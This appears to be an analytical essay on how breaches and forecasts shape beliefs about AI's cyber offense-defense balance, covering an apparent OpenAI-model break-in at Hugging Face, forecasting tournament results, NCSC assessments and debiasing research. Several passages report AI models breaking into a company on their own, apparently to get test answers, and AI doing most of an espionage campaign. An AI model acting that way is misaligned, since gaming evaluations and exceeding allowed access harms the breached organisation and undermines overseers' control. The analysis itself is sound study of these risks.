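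OpenAI could consistently raise its estimate of its models' hacking ability without changing its forecast, because a model that finds more flaws for attackers can also find more for defenders to repair. But OpenAI's argument seems to fit almost any result. OpenAI could take a break-in by its models as evidence that defenders urgently need similar models, and a successful defense using such models as evidence that they work. To make its forecast testable, OpenAI would have to say what result would lower its confidence, such as a rising breach rate among companies that already use its defensive tools.

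Brockman supported his optimism with a story about his own website. A publicly available OpenAI product found 13 security problems there in about 15 minutes, then fixed them in about an hour. Like a breach, the story is vivid but limited evidence. By his own account the site was simple, and many of the problems were probably harmless on their own. If the repairs had broken something, few people would have suffered. A hospital has to keep hundreds of connected systems running while it repairs them, and the defending agents in the 2025 hacking matches did badly at keeping systems running during repairs.

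On August 27, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. It also argued that defenders who acted decisively could make digital systems much safer. OpenAI's April plan already contained both the alarm and the optimism, including a reference to a "limited window." OpenAI therefore held these views before the breach, though the breach may have made the warning more urgent or more persuasive.

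### What each company stood to gain

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy it recommended before and after | Open models that defenders run themselves | Powerful models for vetted defenders |
| How this helps the company | It hosts open models | It sells closed models and decides who gets the less restricted ones |
| Question the breach leaves open | Whether open models help attackers even more | Whether a laboratory can contain its most capable models |

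Delangue expected AI security to become a "huge market" in which open models would probably be "kings", according to The Next Web. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that he had also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defenses. OpenAI used its statement about the breach to invite defenders to apply for its program. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. The statement did advertise OpenAI's models by describing their break-in as "state-of-the-art". Brockman also recommended OpenAI's products, but he told readers that competitors' tools were worth evaluating.

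Hugging Face saw open models as a necessary defense, but OpenAI's Brockman wrote that open-weight models with hacking abilities were only a few months behind the best closed ones, and he expected the next ones to make the threat considerably worse. The wider industry was similarly split. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that dozens of companies, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, were forming an alliance to build open security tools, while safety advocates feared that anyone would soon be able to download models as capable as the ones that had attacked Hugging Face.

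Like the Israelis surveyed around the hospital attack, people saw in this breach support for the views they already held. Each side could cite a fact. Hugging Face analyzed the attack with an open model when commercial ones refused, and criminals can download the same model. Neither fact shows whether defenders or criminals will gain more. The positions were not entirely fixed, though. OpenAI signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, and TechInformed listed Hugging Face among the signatories of OpenAI's letter on cyber defense.

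### How much a public statement reveals

A company has reasons to say certain things whatever its leaders think, so some of its statements are much better evidence of what they believe than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that Delangue had a 95% chance of praising open models after a breach if it had strengthened his belief in them, and a 90% chance if it had not. His praise should then raise our confidence that the breach strengthened his belief from 50% to only 51%.

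An embarrassing admission is more informative. Suppose a company that has changed its mind about a danger has a 40% chance of saying it had underestimated that danger, and a company that hasn't has a 5% chance. If we were 50% confident that a company had changed its mind, the admission should raise our confidence to 89%. Brockman's admission is somewhat weaker evidence, because he was also telling customers that OpenAI's models were more powerful than the company had realized. If the chance that he would have said this without changing his mind was 20% rather than 5%, our confidence should rise to only 67%.

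Actions that require a sacrifice are usually better evidence of what an organization believes than either kind of statement. Slowing its own research can put a laboratory behind its competitors, so OpenAI probably did conclude that its test environments were unsafe. But outsiders can't see how much research it gave up, and it may also have wanted to satisfy regulators. Like the board reorganizations that followed breaches at other companies, the slowdown is better evidence of OpenAI's views on its own weaknesses than of its views on the offense-defense balance.

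Neither company is typical of the many that believe AI has attacked them. Both sell or distribute AI, and both had publicly committed to a view of it before the breach. The attacker was after the answers to a test and wasn't a criminal looking for money. A company with something to gain from a breach is also more likely to discuss it at length. In November 2025, Anthropic made an argument much like OpenAI's when it reported that spies had used its model in an espionage campaign and said that the same abilities were needed for defense. That statement alone can't show whether the campaign changed Anthropic's mind, but it is another example of a developer citing its model's misuse as a reason to use such models.

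Companies that don't sell AI would be better subjects. One example is the engineering firm Arup, which lost about $25 million in 2024 after criminals used a deepfake video call to deceive an employee. Such a firm has little to gain from promoting a particular kind of model, although it may protect its reputation by blaming clever criminals rather than its own payment procedures. If its leaders had written down, before the fraud, how likely they thought such a deception was and whether AI helped attackers or defenders more, comparing those answers with their later ones would be more informative than reading the firm's press releases.

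Delangue told CBS News that companies should have to disclose cyberattacks by AI agents, along with records of what the engineers asked the agents to do and which steps the agents took. Researchers could then study every company that reported an attack, including those with nothing to sell, and could tell from the records whether AI had been involved. They would still miss failed attacks unless companies also had to report those.

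## How accurate forecasts of cyber threats and AI capability have been

In forecasting tournaments, people assign probabilities to events before the outcomes are known, which company leaders rarely do in public. Comparing those probabilities with the outcomes shows the size and direction of the errors. The limited record suggests that people have overestimated the chance of dramatic cyberattacks and underestimated AI capabilities. Because participants weren't chosen for having been attacked, the tournaments can't show how a breach changes a board's beliefs. They do show which mistakes informed people make without a breach, and a breach could correct some of those mistakes and worsen others.

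### Spectacular attacks that didn't happen

The White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament ran until June 2023 on Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers' forecasts. Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck (2023) reported in *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* that 31 of the tournament's 43 questions had a clear yes-or-no answer, and 30 of those answers were "no". For example, the 2022 men's World Cup passed without a successful cyberattack, and nobody publicly reported one on satellite navigation. The only "yes" came when the US government accused Russia of trying to influence the 2022 midterm elections with disinformation. Even events with a recent precedent, such as a major break-in through a software supplier, often did not recur before the question's deadline.

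Metaculus scored each yes-or-no forecast as 1 + log₂(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Complete confidence in the right answer scores 1, a forecast of 50% scores 0, and a confident mistake scores well below 0. The crowd's median forecast averaged 0.43, compared with 0.29 for all yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. A second forecast, which gave more weight to people with good records, averaged 0.64, compared with 0.33 across Metaculus.

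Brooks and colleagues recognized that these scores may look good because the questions were easy. We can check by calculating what someone would have scored if they had given the same answer to all 31.

| Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50% chance of "yes" every time | 0 |
| The crowd's median | 0.43 |
| 30% every time | 0.45 |
| 20% every time | 0.61 |
| Metaculus's weighted forecast | 0.64 |
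| 10% every time | 0.75 |

The crowd did about as well as someone who gave every event a 30% chance, although only 3% of the events happened. Someone who knew nothing about computer security and answered 10% every time would have beaten both the crowd and the weighted forecast. The comparison is rough because the actual scores include one more question, and a few confident mistakes could have worsened them. Some questions also weren't about attacks, such as whether Congress would pass a law funding semiconductors. Still, the crowd seems to have expected more unusual events than occurred.

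Brooks and colleagues concluded that major incidents are fairly rare but attract outsized attention. Their own choice of questions may be an example of this, because people trying to write interesting questions about computer security tend to ask about spectacular attacks, just as a board discussing its risks tends to imagine them.

The organizers had expected experienced security practitioners to judge the likelihood of such events better than the public, but they couldn't test this because they had no separate group of experts to compare with everyone else. About 35% of the early participants were new to Metaculus, and there were signs that experienced users forecast better than newcomers. That would suggest that practice at forecasting helps, but it isn't evidence about whether security knowledge does.

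Chenette's master's thesis, *An Analysis Of Judgment Variability Amongst Cybersecurity Participants When Asked To Forecast*, compared security professionals with other information technology staff across 20 surveys and found no support for the claim that the security professionals' predictions were distinct. This weakens the usual reason for trusting a CISO's forecast over one from other IT staff. It doesn't show that the security professionals were wrong, since both groups could have given the same correct answers. Reid's government experts were more worried than the public, but Chenette's comparison group also worked with computers and probably read much of the same news as the security professionals.

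### Ordinary incidents grew faster than expected

Spectacular attacks are a small part of what companies face. Cyentia's *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts* tested a statistical model of how likely an organization is to suffer any kind of incident within a year. For each of three years, the analysts gave the model only earlier data, had it forecast that year, and compared the forecast with what had happened.

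The model's forecast was most accurate for the year from June 2021. For the year from June 2022, it predicted an increase but underestimated how steep it would be. By the third year, its forecast had caught up with the growth but may have missed the start of a leveling off. This kind of lag is common in models that learn from past trends.

All three outcomes fell within the model's stated range of uncertainty. This is a weak test of calibration, because ranges that contained the outcome only 60% of the time would still contain all three 22% of the time. Still, the result complicates the lesson of the White Hat tournament, because a company that responded to it by expecting fewer attacks of every kind could have underestimated ordinary attacks, which were becoming more common.

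### Whether a state would use AI to disrupt infrastructure

In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative posed the question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). It covered attacks before July 1, 2026, on critical infrastructure in any of the G20's 19 member countries. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts. Their final combined probability was 4%, and no such attack happened.

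That final forecast has a Brier score of 0.04², or 0.0016, which is close to perfect, but the crowd made it when hardly any time remained. A constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.04, also much better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50%. One question can't show whether 4% or 20% was the better estimate, because an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five.

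The final 4% also can't show whether publicized attacks along the way frightened the forecasters. To find out, one would compare each day's forecast with the dates of those attacks and allow for the approaching deadline. If forecasters start at 20% and think the predicted attack is equally likely on any day, they should be down to about 11% halfway through and below 1% in the last week. A crowd that stayed at 20% for six months would therefore be growing more alarmed. If salience affected the forecasts, they should jump after a vivid attack and then fall faster than the passing of time could explain.

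By the same reasoning, 4% was rather high for the end of the period. Some forecasters had probably not revised their answers, since they made only about five forecasts each in 28 weeks. Others may have suspected that an earlier attack would turn out to qualify.

RAND gave its forecasters background material with many alarming facts, including Anthropic's report that AI had done 80–90% of the work in a Chinese espionage campaign and a survey in which half of infrastructure organizations said they had faced an AI-powered attack. Neither fact is a base rate for the event they were forecasting, because espionage doesn't cut off electricity and most attacks on infrastructure organizations disrupt little. The forecasters did not let these facts inflate their final estimates.

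Some of RAND's conditions were easy to meet. Two hours of disruption or $1 million in losses would have been enough, and AI-written phishing emails would have counted if credible reports described the attack as AI-enabled. Other conditions were strict, such as the limit to 19 countries. Poland was not one of them, so the question excluded an attempt to disrupt Poland's power grid the month the question opened. Britain and the European Union linked the attackers to Russia's FSB security service. Investigators often can't tell whether attackers used AI, so an answer of "no" means only that nobody credibly reported such an attack.

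### How Britain's cyber agency did

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, uses words with fixed probability ranges in its forecasts. "Unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "almost certain" means at least 95%. Two of its AI assessments are now old enough to check, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025).

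| What the NCSC judged | Made in | Stated likelihood | Events by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | 2024 | Almost certain | Unclear, because incident counts rose and then fell |
| Attackers will achieve the more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | 2024 | Unlikely | The first publicly known large case came in late 2025 |
| AI will mostly improve existing methods of attack, to 2027 | 2025 | Highly likely | Supported so far |
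| AI will further shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation | 2025 | Almost certain | The time has shortened, but AI's share of the change is unknown |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks will exist by 2027 | 2025 | Unlikely | AI models broke into a company on their own in July 2026 |

The NCSC forecast attack methods well. Constantin (2026) reported in *NCSC annual review* that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on familiar techniques such as stolen passwords, deception and known flaws. At large organizations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, all of which predate chatbots.

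The NCSC's most confident forecast, that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, is hard to judge. Its annual count of nationally significant incidents rose from 89 to 204 in 2025, then fell to 80 in 2026, so the forecast looks right through 2025 but wrong once 2026 is included. The counts cover only incidents that the agency learned of and considered serious. The NCSC also never said which count would test the forecast, or how to separate AI's effect from other causes.

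In May 2025 the NCSC forecast that fully automated attacks were "unlikely" before 2027 and that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". Within six months, Anthropic reported the espionage campaign in which AI had done most of the work, and fourteen months after the forecast, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If we treat "unlikely" as 30%, the forecast's Brier score is 0.49 if that break-in counts as a fully automated attack, and 0.09 if it doesn't and no other case appears before 2027. The NCSC could reasonably reply that no criminal or spy is known to have carried out such an attack without human help, and that the models at Hugging Face used familiar techniques. But it underestimated how soon AI would be able to run an intrusion from start to finish.

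The NCSC's 2024 assessment shows the same tendency. It expected AI to give attackers little or no help in moving through a network after breaking in. Within months of the end of the two-year forecast period, a model had completed AISI's 32-step attack on a mock corporate network. The NCSC had qualified its forecasts somewhat. The 2024 assessment assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and the 2025 one warned that "technical surprise is likely."

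So far, AI's abilities have grown faster than the attacks that use them. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of such flaws. They may see one soon, since attackers need time to turn new discoveries into attacks and many organizations are slow to install patches. The gap is also consistent with defenders finding the flaws first.

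In the NCSC's annual review, its chief, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. The agency still expected defenders to keep the "structural advantage", because they control the systems under attack and can change them. An organization can therefore forecast many more attacks without believing that AI favors attackers. Someone who saw only the headline about Horne's warning would probably conclude that the agency thought attackers would have the advantage.

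### Why so few predictions can be scored

The NCSC's forecasts are unusually precise for the security industry. Many security companies publish predictions every year, but Chenette noted that nobody had tested the premise behind them, that experts can foresee events better than other people. Cyentia observed that many people make predictions about cyber risk but far fewer check them later. A typical prediction, such as that criminals will "increasingly" use AI, includes no quantity and no source that could prove it wrong.

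Even the NCSC often gives its forecasts a probability but no threshold. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), for example, it considers AI highly likely to increase the "speed, scale and efficiency" of hostile actions. That forecast would be true even if attackers became only 2% faster, so readers learn little from it.

The NCSC's newer forecasts are somewhat better. It thinks attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. This forecast specifies a type of event and a date, but someone will still have to decide what counts as "AI-powered" and how investigators could prove it. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* describes another NCSC forecast, that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" by 2028. RAND needed several hundred words to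 define a similar event precisely enough to score forecasts of it.

Even a well-written forecasting question can't be scored if the data it depends on are no longer published. The White Hat organizers wrote questions about the cost of a ransomware kit and the share of organizations that would suffer at least ten successful phishing attacks. They planned to take the answers from annual reports by companies such as Microsoft and Proofpoint, but the companies stopped publishing those statistics. Six of the 43 questions ended without a usable answer. Vendors can drop a statistic for any reason, including that it no longer helps sales, so outsiders can't rely on them for the figures needed to test the vendors' own predictions.

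This scarcity limits what anyone can conclude about the industry's judgment. Most of the predictions that can be scored come from tournaments, whose participants knew they would be scored. Salespeople and conference speakers don't expect to be scored, and their predictions may be much less accurate.

### Most forecasters expected too little of AI

Forecasts of AI capability are easier to score because researchers regularly run models on standard tests. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. The research group Epoch AI later compared their predictions with the results.

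| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
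| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly right about mathematics and slightly too optimistic about software repair. Their largest error on any test was in hacking, where they expected a gain of 27 percentage points and the models gained 47. Epoch AI identified two likely mistakes from the reasons some forecasters gave. Some thought the test looked hard, so they didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts unwelcome attention. The second mistake was about how companies would behave, so it is weak evidence of how well the forecasters understood AI.

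Three-quarters of these forecasters saw a greater than 10% chance that machines able to outperform humans at every task would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Despite their worry about the distant future, they underestimated how good AI would be at hacking within the next twelve months. They also expected the public to become about three times as concerned about technology as it did.

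Other groups' forecasts were further off. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of top accuracy in scored tournaments). Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted. AI passed that level a year early and reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

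Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did better and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He blamed his own early errors partly on hedging. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued.

These misses don't each count as separate evidence that people underestimate AI. If one unexpected improvement in training raises scores in mathematics, coding and hacking together, a forecaster who didn't anticipate it will be wrong about all three. Ten bad forecasts from the same 18 months may all come from one surprise. A review of a period of slow progress could find that forecasters overestimated AI.

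Some forecasters expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own development and then surpassing humans within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. But Todd pointed out that the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion.

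### The same cautious habit can help or hurt

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest comparison of experts and superforecasters, asked 169 of them to predict risks such as war, pandemics and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. The results suggest why people good at forecasting did badly on AI.

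| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we score these as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58. Both groups would have done much better by answering 50% every time. There were only four questions, and all depended on the same kind of technology.

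Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that predicted no change. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. The forecasters also expected too much of some technologies. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide removed directly from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount.

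Predicting little change would also have won the White Hat tournament, but it fails badly when AI models improve several times over in a year. After decades of false alarms, a security chief may have correctly learned that predicted catastrophes usually don't happen, and then wrongly applied that lesson to AI progress. The availability heuristic might explain why people overestimate the chance of a cyber catastrophe and underestimate AI progress, since it is easier to picture hackers shutting down a World Cup than a machine that can handle hacking tasks six times as long a year from now. None of these forecasting projects tested that explanation.

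The next forecasts to check link AI's abilities to the harm it does. In May and June 2026, the panel that Todd had joined answered questions about cybercrime, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The FBI had received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025, up from $10.3 billion for 2022. The experts predicted future losses if AI remains a capable assistant through 2030, and if it instead comes to match or surpass the best humans at nearly everything.

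| Reported losses | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | If growth since 2022 continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | About $26 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | About $42 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | About $86 billion |

The last column extends the 2022 to 2025 growth rate of about 27% a year. The median expert's forecast falls below this trend by 2031, even for a world with superhuman AI. Growth rates tend to fall as totals rise, so the experts may be right. But they may be repeating the error people made on Cybench, where they didn't extend a steep trend. The FBI's figure for 2026 will be the first test.

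The panelists who predicted high losses argued that AI gives attackers the advantage, because people are easy to deceive and old systems are hard to defend. Forecasters have rarely tied a belief about the offense-defense balance to a number, as these panelists did. Reported losses are an imperfect test of that belief, because they also depend on how many criminals there are and how many victims go to the FBI.

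### When alarm lands nearer the truth

If people tend to overestimate dramatic attacks and underestimate AI, a frightening breach can make their beliefs about AI more accurate while making their beliefs about attacks less accurate. A hypothetical board believes the best AI models can complete 30% of professional hacking tasks, when the true figure is 82%. It also puts its own chance of a serious breach next year at 20%, when the true chance is 25%. Then criminals break in, apparently with AI's help, and the directors raise both estimates sharply.

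| | Before the breach | After the breach | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking tasks that AI can complete | 30% | 75% | 82% |
| Chance of a serious breach next year | 20% | 60% | 25% |

The directors' error about AI shrinks from 52 percentage points to 7, while their error about their own risk grows from 5 points to 35. The breach may not have justified either change. A rival board that stayed calm would estimate its own risk more accurately and AI's capabilities much less accurately. Options investors also became more accurate after Hurricane Sandy.

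Whether a belief is correct is therefore poor evidence of whether someone reasoned well or was biased. A researcher who wanted to tell whether salience influenced the directors' beliefs would have to ask what they learned from the breach, regardless of whether they turned out to be right. To judge whether the directors should now change their plans, the researcher would also need to know whether those beliefs were correct.

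The two estimates are also easy to confuse. Directors who know that AI hacks well may conclude that disaster is close, although attackers still have to choose a target, get past its defenders and find a way to profit. Others may conclude that AI can't do much because no disaster has come, which was the more serious mistake in the forecasts about AI. Todd and most other forecasters badly underestimated what AI could do, but they were right that it would have little visible effect on employment and economic output by late 2026. AI's abilities can grow for some time before they have large effects outside the laboratory.

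Fright is also an unreliable basis for a correct belief because it fades, as it did at companies near hurricanes. A board that raised its estimate of AI's abilities because of one bad week may drift back toward its old estimate of 30% as the memory weakens, even though the models keep improving.

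## What corrects these judgments, and what has been tested

Fear can bring a board's beliefs about AI closer to the truth, but it fades, so a board needs a method that works as well in a year without attacks as it does after a breach. Researchers have tested several methods on forecasters, students and intelligence analysts. A short course in probability has the best evidence, though the gain is modest. One technique widely taught to intelligence analysts did not improve their accuracy. None of the participants were directors responding to an attack on their own company, so applying the results to boards takes some guesswork.

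### An hour of training in probability

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored yearly tournaments in which volunteers forecast political and economic events, such as whether Russia would test a missile by a given date. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course lasting less than an hour. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to revise a forecast only as far as new evidence justified, and to average independent estimates. It also warned them about common biases.

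Trained forecasters had better Brier scores in all four tournaments, by 10–12% in the first two and 6–7% in the last two. The improvement in the first tournament was equivalent to only giving the correct answer a probability of 56% instead of 54% on every yes-or-no question.

Trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each nine-month tournament, and the benefit carried over to questions the course hadn't covered. But Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. A board that makes one forecast a year gets much less practice, and the course might help it less.

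*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%, and that training and teamwork together reduced this to 1%. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that the most accurate forecasters spent longer on their answers and revised them more often. Frequent revision may improve forecasts, or people who revise often may follow the news more closely.

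### One session on bias

The same intelligence community paid for tests of a different kind of training, aimed at particular errors of judgment. In each of the two experiments in *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), people watched a half-hour video or played an hour-long computer game about three biases, six in all. The six included confirmation bias, which is looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks, and judging probability by resemblance, which led Tversky and Kahneman's subjects to ignore the proportions of engineers and lawyers.

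| Training | Reduction in bias right afterward | Reduction 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, with practice and personal feedback | At least 32% | At least 24% |
| Video | At least 19% | At least 19% |

These effects are larger than those of the forecasting course, but Morewedge and colleagues tested how biased people's answers were on sets of problems, while Chang and colleagues tested whether people predicted real events correctly. A person can reduce a bias by a third and still forecast only slightly better, because most forecasting errors have other causes. The six biases also didn't include the availability heuristic, so the experiments don't establish that such training would reduce a vivid attack's influence on people's judgments.

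Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the game changed a decision that students made without knowing it was a test of the game. They analyzed the answers of 290 business students in Paris to an adapted version of a 1988 teaching case. In the case, a racing team must decide whether to race on a cold day despite a history of engine failures, a decision modeled on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. One graph showed the temperature at each race in which the engine had failed, and it revealed no clear pattern on its own. A second graph showed the races without a failure. Only students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

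Among students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% wrongly chose to race. Among those who had played it, 58.8% did, which is still a majority. That is a fall of 13 percentage points, or about 19%, although the figure in the study's abstract is 29%.

The students chose their own training sessions, so the more careful ones may have signed up earlier. Sellier and colleagues partly addressed this by looking only at students who played the game within three days of the case, before or after. The gap was wider in this group, with 48% of those who trained before the case choosing to race, against 73% of those who trained after it. It is less clear whether the effect lasted. Of the students who had trained about six to seven weeks before the case, 63% chose to race, which was not significantly worse than the 57% among those who had trained 11 days before. But the earlier group had only 57 students,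 and their advantage over untrained students could also be due to chance.

The mistake in the racing case closely resembles that of a board that counts only breaches, because both leave out the cases where nothing went wrong. Including those cases made the danger look greater in the racing case, so counting them does not always reassure people.

### Base rates and scores

In the last forecasting tournament, trained participants could tick boxes to report which parts of the course they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes (groups of similar past events) were the most accurate. The scores compared people who had answered the same question, so easy questions don't explain this. But better forecasters may be more likely to look for comparison classes. Trained participants reported using them in only 580 of about 6,700 explanations.

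Chang and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments and found that telling people about biases was the least effective remedy. Teaching people to find a comparison class reduced base-rate neglect more than warning them about it did. Reading about the availability heuristic therefore doesn't protect a director from it, but a slide showing last year's breach rate among similar companies may help. Stating the rate as "4 in 40 companies" instead of "10%" may also help, because people often reason better with counts.

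A base rate is only useful if the future resembles the past. Using one would have improved most forecasts of spectacular cyberattacks, but predicting no change in AI's abilities worked badly. For forecasts of AI's abilities, the useful baseline is how fast test scores have been rising, not their past average.

The effect of scoring is harder to evaluate because every forecaster in the tournaments received accuracy scores and rankings as questions closed (Good Authority, *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*). The tournaments therefore measured what training adds to scoring, not what scoring does by itself. Experience alone seems to have made little difference. In the second tournament, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both had an average Brier score of 0.39.

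Laboratory experiments are more encouraging. Several found that feedback improved calibration, but the improvement may not carry over to other subjects. Morewedge and colleagues cite weather forecasters, who judge the chance of rain well but are still overconfident about general knowledge. Weather forecasters also learn daily whether they were right, whereas a company may wait years for a serious breach. A CISO could get useful feedback by also forecasting frequent events, such as how many staff will fall for a test email next month or how many critical patches will be late. That practice may improve forecasts of breaches, but the weather forecasters' example gives reason for doubt.

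### Techniques for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have long taught analysts structured techniques, which are fixed procedures for examining evidence. In a test of similar methods during the first tournament, some forecasters learned to question their assumptions, identify the main causes at work and imagine the best and worst cases. Their Brier scores improved by 11%, about as much as those of people trained in probability.

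Analysis of competing hypotheses, one of the best-known techniques, did worse. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, records in a table which evidence conflicts with each, and favors the explanation with the fewest conflicts. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave a probability problem to analysts who had just learned the technique and to colleagues who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. This may be partly because the table doesn't require an analyst to consider base rates.

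Simple arithmetic worked much better. Mandel and his colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, and the average error fell by 61%. A board could do the same. Suppose a director puts the chance that AI has helped attackers more at 60%, defenders more at 30%, and both equally at 50%. These add up to 140%, so at least one is too high. Averaging the directors' corrected answers cancels some of their errors, provided they write their answers down before anyone speaks. Averaging doesn't remove an error they all share, such as one caused by the same frightening presentation.

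### Splitting an attack into steps

"How much does AI help attackers?" is too broad for most experts to answer with a number, and averaging their answers doesn't solve that problem, so some researchers divide it into smaller questions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different kinds of attack. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. The models also divide the chance of success into the steps of the attack. The researchers first estimated every number without AI, then estimated how AI would change it.

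The following example uses invented figures for extortion with ransomware.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 20% | 25% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
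| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $67.5 million |

Damage more than triples, but the chance that an attempt succeeds rises only from 2% to 3.75%. The rest of the increase comes from more groups making more attempts. Someone who saw only the total could easily conclude that attacking had become more than three times as easy. Multiplying the probabilities of each step also helps correct for people's tendency to overestimate an intruder's chance of completing a long series of steps.

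But errors multiply too. If each of four factors is 50% too high, the result is about five times the true value. The figures also cover only what AI does for attackers. An estimate of the offense-defense balance would need matching figures for defenders who use AI to spot intruders or repair flaws.

Murray and colleagues estimated AI's effects in one of the nine models using a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons anonymously, and revise. Nine security experts took part in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The experts estimated how each factor would change if AI could complete increasingly hard hacking tasks. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attacks has no upper limit. They also disagreed more as the tasks got harder,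 so the estimates were least certain for the capable AI that matters most now.

In seven of the nine models, AI as it stood in 2025 increased the total risk, but Murray and colleagues advised against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They hoped that publishing the numbers would help experts find where they disagree. Two directors can't do that if one just says "AI favors attackers" and the other says it doesn't.

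### Language models as panelists

A Delphi study with three rounds usually takes three or four months, and AI can change a lot in that time. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether language models could replace the experts and finish in minutes. They gave one model five roles with different specialties and had each role estimate a quantity and explain its answer. They could then give the roles an anonymous summary and run another round.

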